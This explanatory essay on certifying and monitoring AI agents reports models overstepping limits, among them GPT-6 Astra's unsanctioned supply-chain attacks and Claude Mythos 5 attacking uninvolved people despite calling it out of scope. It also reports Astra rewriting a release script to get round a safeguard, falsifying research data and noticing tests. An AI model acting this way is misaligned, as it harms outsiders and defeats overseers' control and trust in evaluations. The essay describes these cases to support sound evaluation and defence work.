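The words "first test of this version" matter because a developer who tests many versions is more likely to get a pass by chance. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of getting through 299 runs without a failure. If the developer adjusts the prompt ten times without improving the agent, and tests each version on new files, the chance that at least one version passes is 40%. A buyer who sees only the last test can't tell how many versions were tested.

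### The same template applied to GPT-6 Astra

Published results rarely come in this form, but a reader can often fill in the certificate from what was published. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), which reports a test of OpenAI's model from before its release. The researchers gave the model difficult hacking exercises and recorded whether it attacked anyone outside the exercises. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker hides malicious code in software that the real target uses.

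| Line | AISI's test |
|---|---|
| System | Pre-release GPT-6 Astra at maximum reasoning effort, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off |
| Condition | A hacking exercise in which earlier attempts have failed and internet access seems to have been left on by accident |
| Property | The model tries to deliver malicious code to an open-source project outside the exercise |
| Judge | Language models, with human review |
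| Test | Five runs per scenario, up to 200 turns each, with every tool simulated by another model |
| Result | 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5 |

The exact percentages come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), which says the model "completed" an attack in 29.2% of runs. AISI's description of this stage also includes attempts that the simulated project maintainer blocked.

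The number of runs behind the 29.2% figure is unclear. AISI had a language model write 100 scenarios, set aside the ten that most often led Astra out of bounds in early tests, and used the other 90 to measure behaviour more broadly. Five runs of each would make 450, but no whole number of attacks out of 450 rounds to 29.2%. Either a few runs are missing (131 attacks in 449 runs would fit) or the figure includes all 100 scenarios (146 in 500).

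If the roughly 450 runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 25% to 34%. If all five runs of each scenario ended the same way, AISI would in effect have 90 results, and the interval would be about 20% to 39%. Both intervals apply only to scenarios written by the same procedure, not to hacking exercises in general, because AISI told the scenario-writing model which kinds of situation were likely to bring out the behaviour.

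OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, reports that Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%, on an earlier version of the test. AISI then made the simulation more realistic, and its later report gives a rate more than twice as high. The scenarios or the scoring may also have changed, so we can't attribute the whole increase to realism. Still, anyone who quotes either percentage has to say which version of the test it comes from.

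### What does 29.2% say about the released model?

The result shows that Astra, without its classifiers, sometimes attacks outsiders without being asked in simulations of this kind. Some runs ended while the model was still struggling to create a fake account, so the attack rate in these scenarios might have been higher with more time.

AISI's result doesn't measure how often the released product does this. OpenAI's classifiers are meant to block such attacks, and the company also monitors all tool use in the released system. If these safeguards stopped 90% of the attacks, 2.9% of runs in AISI's scenarios would still contain a successful attempt, and if they stopped 99%, 0.3% would. Knowing which figure is closer would require testing the safeguards on these attacks. Results for other misbehaviour are a poor guide because detection rates vary widely. OpenAI found that a monitor with access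 to everything caught every attack on a planted decoy, while the first stage of its production monitoring caught almost no deliberate underperformance on a set of multiple-choice questions.

The rate in ordinary work also appears to be far lower. In a deployment simulation with 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's final turns (0.063%) for serious misbehaviour, less than a four-hundredth of AISI's figure. The two tests count different things under different conditions, so both figures can be accurate.

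Souly and colleagues think that Astra's awareness of the simulation may have caused some of its attacks. Astra sometimes justified an attack by saying that the target wasn't real. Some of the errors it pointed out were genuine, but it also claimed that a 64-character string had only 63 characters and must therefore be fake. The researchers still consider the behaviour worrying, partly because the attacks broke the instructions whether or not the targets were real.

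Barnett and Thiergart anticipated much of this in *What AI Evaluations for Preventing Catastrophic Risks Can and Cannot Do* (2024). They argued that evaluations can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound, and can't robustly assess the risks from autonomous systems. Since then, evaluators have become much better at measuring what agents do unasked, and real incidents have given them something to compare their tests with. But assessing the risks from autonomous systems robustly has arguably become harder, because models now notice tests more often.

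AISI's later work also shows why a certificate must describe a model's actions, not its stated views. In July 2026, during an AISI evaluation, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation with simulated tools. The researchers edited the summary of earlier steps that the model was working from, adding evidence that the target was a real, uninvolved person.

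When asked after about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said that the attack would harm real people and was out of scope. But when it simply continued its task, it attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits. With an added section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they said attacking would cause harm. A payment agent might similarly identify a forged invoice when an evaluator asks about it, then pay it during a long task.

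The payment certificate must define approval precisely. In the ten scenarios that most often led to attacks, Astra asked for permission in 82% of runs. The same automated reply always told it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as permission. If a payment agent asks "Shall I release the money?" and a script answers "Please continue", the script is part of the system, so the certificate requires approval from a named employee.

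### Is the system in use the one that was tested?

A test of a pre-release model does not establish how the released version behaves. In December 2026, AISI published another test, of the successor model GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released one had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

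Someone who holds the model's files can compute a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of a file changes. A customer of an online service sees only the model's answers, so they must compare those statistically. Suppose the tested agent withheld payment on one borderline file in 90% of runs. With about 100 new runs, the customer has a 90% chance of noticing a fall to 80%, and a 5% chance of a false alarm. At ten cents a run, this costs $10. Noticing a fall to 89% takes about 8,000 runs, or $800.

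Comparing whole answers to many prompts can detect more kinds of change. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from commercial services with answers from the original open-weight models. With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test detected a typical alteration 77% of the time. Of 31 services offering Llama models, 11 gave answers with a different distribution from that of the published weights. A provider may have compressed the model to save money, without intending to deceive anyone. A provider who wants to cheat could recognise the test prompts and send only those to the right model, so customers should mix them with ordinary requests. Such comparisons also won't detect a version that differs only when a rare trigger appears.

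Attested hardware gives stronger evidence. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the processor. When the service starts, the processor uses this key to sign a hash of the software and model it has loaded, and the customer compares that hash with the one on the certificate. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found that running language models in the GPUs' protected mode usually slowed them by less than 7%. The customer has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the key. The signed hash must also cover the system prompt and the filters, or the provider can change them without changing the hash.

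A cryptographic proof of inference removes the need to trust the hardware. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, which fixes them without revealing them, and then proves that a particular answer came from those weights. Producing the proof is slow. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reported proofs in under 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters. At 15 minutes each, a company with 1,000 payment requests a day would need about 250 hours of computing daily, even if every request took only one proof. Newer methods may be faster, but the largest models are many times bigger than the one tested. The company could instead demand proofs for only a few requests, chosen at random after the agent has answered. If the provider used the wrong model for 5% of requests, 59 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching it.

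All of these methods establish only that the system is the same. They don't show that it behaves well.

### Which changes void a certificate?

In 2024, AISI listed changes after release that may call for new tests. They include model updates, new tools such as web search, fine-tuning and longer context windows, as well as outside advances that let users get more out of a model. For the payment agent, any of the following would void the certificate:

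- **Weights.** The supplier replaces or fine-tunes the model. AISI's figure for GPT-6 Astra, for example, isn't a measurement of GPT-6.2 Astra.
- **System prompt.** Someone edits the agent's instructions. In AISI's ten most troublesome scenarios, the added sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" cut Astra's attacks from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Deleting such a sentence could have the opposite effect.
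- **Tools.** The company lets the agent issue refunds or edit supplier files.
- **Memory.** The agent begins to keep notes or to work from summaries of earlier sessions. An error in a summary can then affect every later decision.
- **Traffic.** Forgers invent a new technique. A change in the proportions of the three tested kinds does no harm, because each has its own limit, but a fourth kind has none.

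A change of product can be easy to overlook when the model stays the same. Less than four weeks after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents powered by the same model. An evaluator who had certified Astra as a chatbot could not assume that the result held for these agents. In the same month, OpenAI corrected some of the card's health scores because a test had been misconfigured. A certificate therefore needs a dated record of corrections and a way to reach everyone who relied on the old version.

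After a small change to the agent, comparing the two versions to show that nothing important has changed usually takes many more runs than certifying the new one from scratch.

### Checking the agent every day

The requests can change even if the system doesn't, so the company should keep counting failures after release. But each time it tests the running count, it risks another false alarm. If it repeats an ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate at regular intervals, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five tests and 32% after 50.

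A sequential test allows any number of looks. Suppose the company wants an alarm if the agent pays more than 1% of forged requests, and is mainly worried about a rise to 3%. It keeps a running score that starts at 1:

- When the agent pays a forger, multiply the score by 3, which is 3% / 1%.
- When it withholds payment from one, multiply the score by 0.98, which is 97% / 99%.
- Raise the alarm if the score reaches 20.

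As long as the failure rate is at most 1%, the score doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the company checks it. This holds even if the mix of forgeries changes, as long as the chance of failure on each new request stays at or below 1%. Four payments among the first 72 forgeries would set off the alarm. If the true rate rose to 3%, the alarm would typically take about 250 forged requests to go off.

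To renew a certificate, the company needs a second score that rises with each success, because the absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the agent is still good enough. With a score designed for an agent that fails 0.5% of the time, for example, the company needs to see 118 forgeries in a row go unpaid to show that the failure rate is below 3%. An ordinary test needs 99, so being able to check the result at any time takes about a fifth more data.

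AISI's optstop tool keeps running an evaluation where the results are uncertain and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough. A certificate based on such a test should state the stopping rule, because the confidence level depends on it.

Sequential tests can't correct for failures that nobody reports. If investigators take three months to discover a fraud, the score is three months out of date, and frauds they never discover are left out. The company can discover fraud sooner by sending a random sample of payments to investigators every week.

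### A rule that holds whatever the model writes

The company could also take the final decision away from the model. Suppose every supplier registers a public key and uses the matching secret key to sign the account number, amount and invoice number on each invoice. A small program, the gate, holds the only password to the bank. When the agent requests a payment, the gate sends the money only if the signature matches those exact details and it has not already paid the invoice.

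Without the secret key, a forger can't produce a valid signature in any realistic amount of time. So the gate won't pay a forged invoice even if the agent overlooks the forgery, recognises a test, or finds the factors of RSA-2048 in the covering email. The failure rate of the model no longer matters for this property. What matters is the chance that a key or the gate fails:

P(a forger gets paid) ≤ P(a key is stolen or wrongly registered) + P(a payment avoids the gate) + P(the gate has a bug that a forger can use)

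If the company estimates these chances at 0.5%, 0.1% and 0.1% a year, the total is at most 0.7% a year, however many invoices forgers send. But these figures are judgements about the company's staff and software, and testing the model will not improve them.

In *Conflux*, Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026) give a general argument for putting such rules outside the model. A file from a real supplier and one from a forger can contain exactly the same text. A deterministic safeguard that sees only the text and the user's request must treat both files alike, so it either pays the forger or refuses the real supplier. To tell them apart, it needs to know who wrote each file, and that information has to come from a record outside the model.

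Their own rule is broader than a signature check. It allows an action only if every person whose information influenced it has permission for that action. They prove that the rule can't be broken under five assumptions, which for the payment agent would mean roughly the following:

- Every payment passes through the gate.
- The system keeps an accurate record of who wrote each piece of information, even after the agent has summarised or copied it.
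- The gate refuses to act if that record is missing or empty.
- It checks permissions at the moment of payment, so a supplier removed yesterday has none today.
- It checks the payment that will actually go out, not the agent's description of it.

Capable agents make the first assumption less reliable. In OpenAI's deployment simulation, a safeguard allowed software releases only from an approved branch of the code, and Astra rewrote the release script to permit an exception. In another task, it wrote directly to the database after the normal route was blocked. A payment agent that can edit the gate's code or register new suppliers could defeat the rule in the same way.

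Human error can also let models bypass part of a test. In AISI's December test, models had to break into a simulated company network. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a misconfigured router let them reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, a route AISI hadn't intended.

Such a rule also guarantees less than the company wants. A dishonest supplier can sign an invoice for goods that never arrived, and a criminal who takes over a supplier's signing computer will pass every check. The broader rule can block useful work too. An invoice influences the payment, so the company would have to give each supplier a narrow permission to receive money for its own invoices. If the agent then consults an email from a stranger, the rule blocks the payment, even if the email is harmless. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt claim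 only that their rule prevents unauthorised actions, not that the agent will finish its tasks. Their runs on AgentDojo, an agent benchmark, covered only tasks that read information, so they don't test the rule on actions with real effects.

### Evaluators who see more than the final model

A certificate for a released model doesn't cover what happened before release. The OpenAI agents that broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an internal test, so even a perfect examination of the model that customers later received could not have prevented the break-in.

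An evaluator who looks only at the final version of a model can also miss how it came to behave well. During training, OpenAI tracks how often Astra's written reasoning about oversight seems to guide its actions, because such reasoning may later become unreadable or disappear from the text. It also found that Astra became better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning during training. Suppose an early version of the payment agent writes "this looks like a test, so I'll hold the payment", and the final version holds the payment without comment. An evaluator who sees both versions has a reason to doubt that the final one would hold the payment outside a test, which the final version alone doesn't provide.

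Partly for this reason, Apollo Research argues that outsiders should assess training runs. It concedes that developers know far more about their own runs than an outsider could learn. But understanding how a model begins to scheme takes different skills from building one, and an outside group could develop those skills by working with several companies. The group could inspect confidential material and publish only its conclusion. Apollo adds that this arrangement works only if such assessments become normal practice and don't depend on one cooperative developer. The public would still have to trust the conclusion without seeing the evidence, so the certificate would need to state how independent the assessor is.

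Outside evaluators currently work under much tighter limits. Some get no access before a release, others get less than a week, and a few get more than 20 working days. Apollo had three days with a nearly final version of Astra and could read its reasoning on two of those days. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Astra falsified nothing in another 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm false data would do.

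That last result gives an upper bound of about 0.015% on the rate, by the zero-failure formula. Yet Apollo told OpenAI that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. Astra had mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at one reasoning setting and 51% at the highest, and testing time was short.

### What does the law ask for?

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date methods and to document adversarial testing. It doesn't require them or an outside evaluator to attest that a model's failure rate under a stated condition does not exceed a stated limit.

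The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, come closer to requiring a conditional claim. Developers must test these systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. They must also tell users how accurate the system is and which foreseeable circumstances could change that. If an outside body issues a certificate, that certificate lasts at most four or five years, depending on the type of system, which is a long time when the supplier may replace the model every few months. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

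Paying suppliers isn't among the high-risk uses that the Act lists. If the company wants a limit on how often its agent pays forgers, it will have to write that limit into its contract with the agent's vendor, along with the right to retest after every change.
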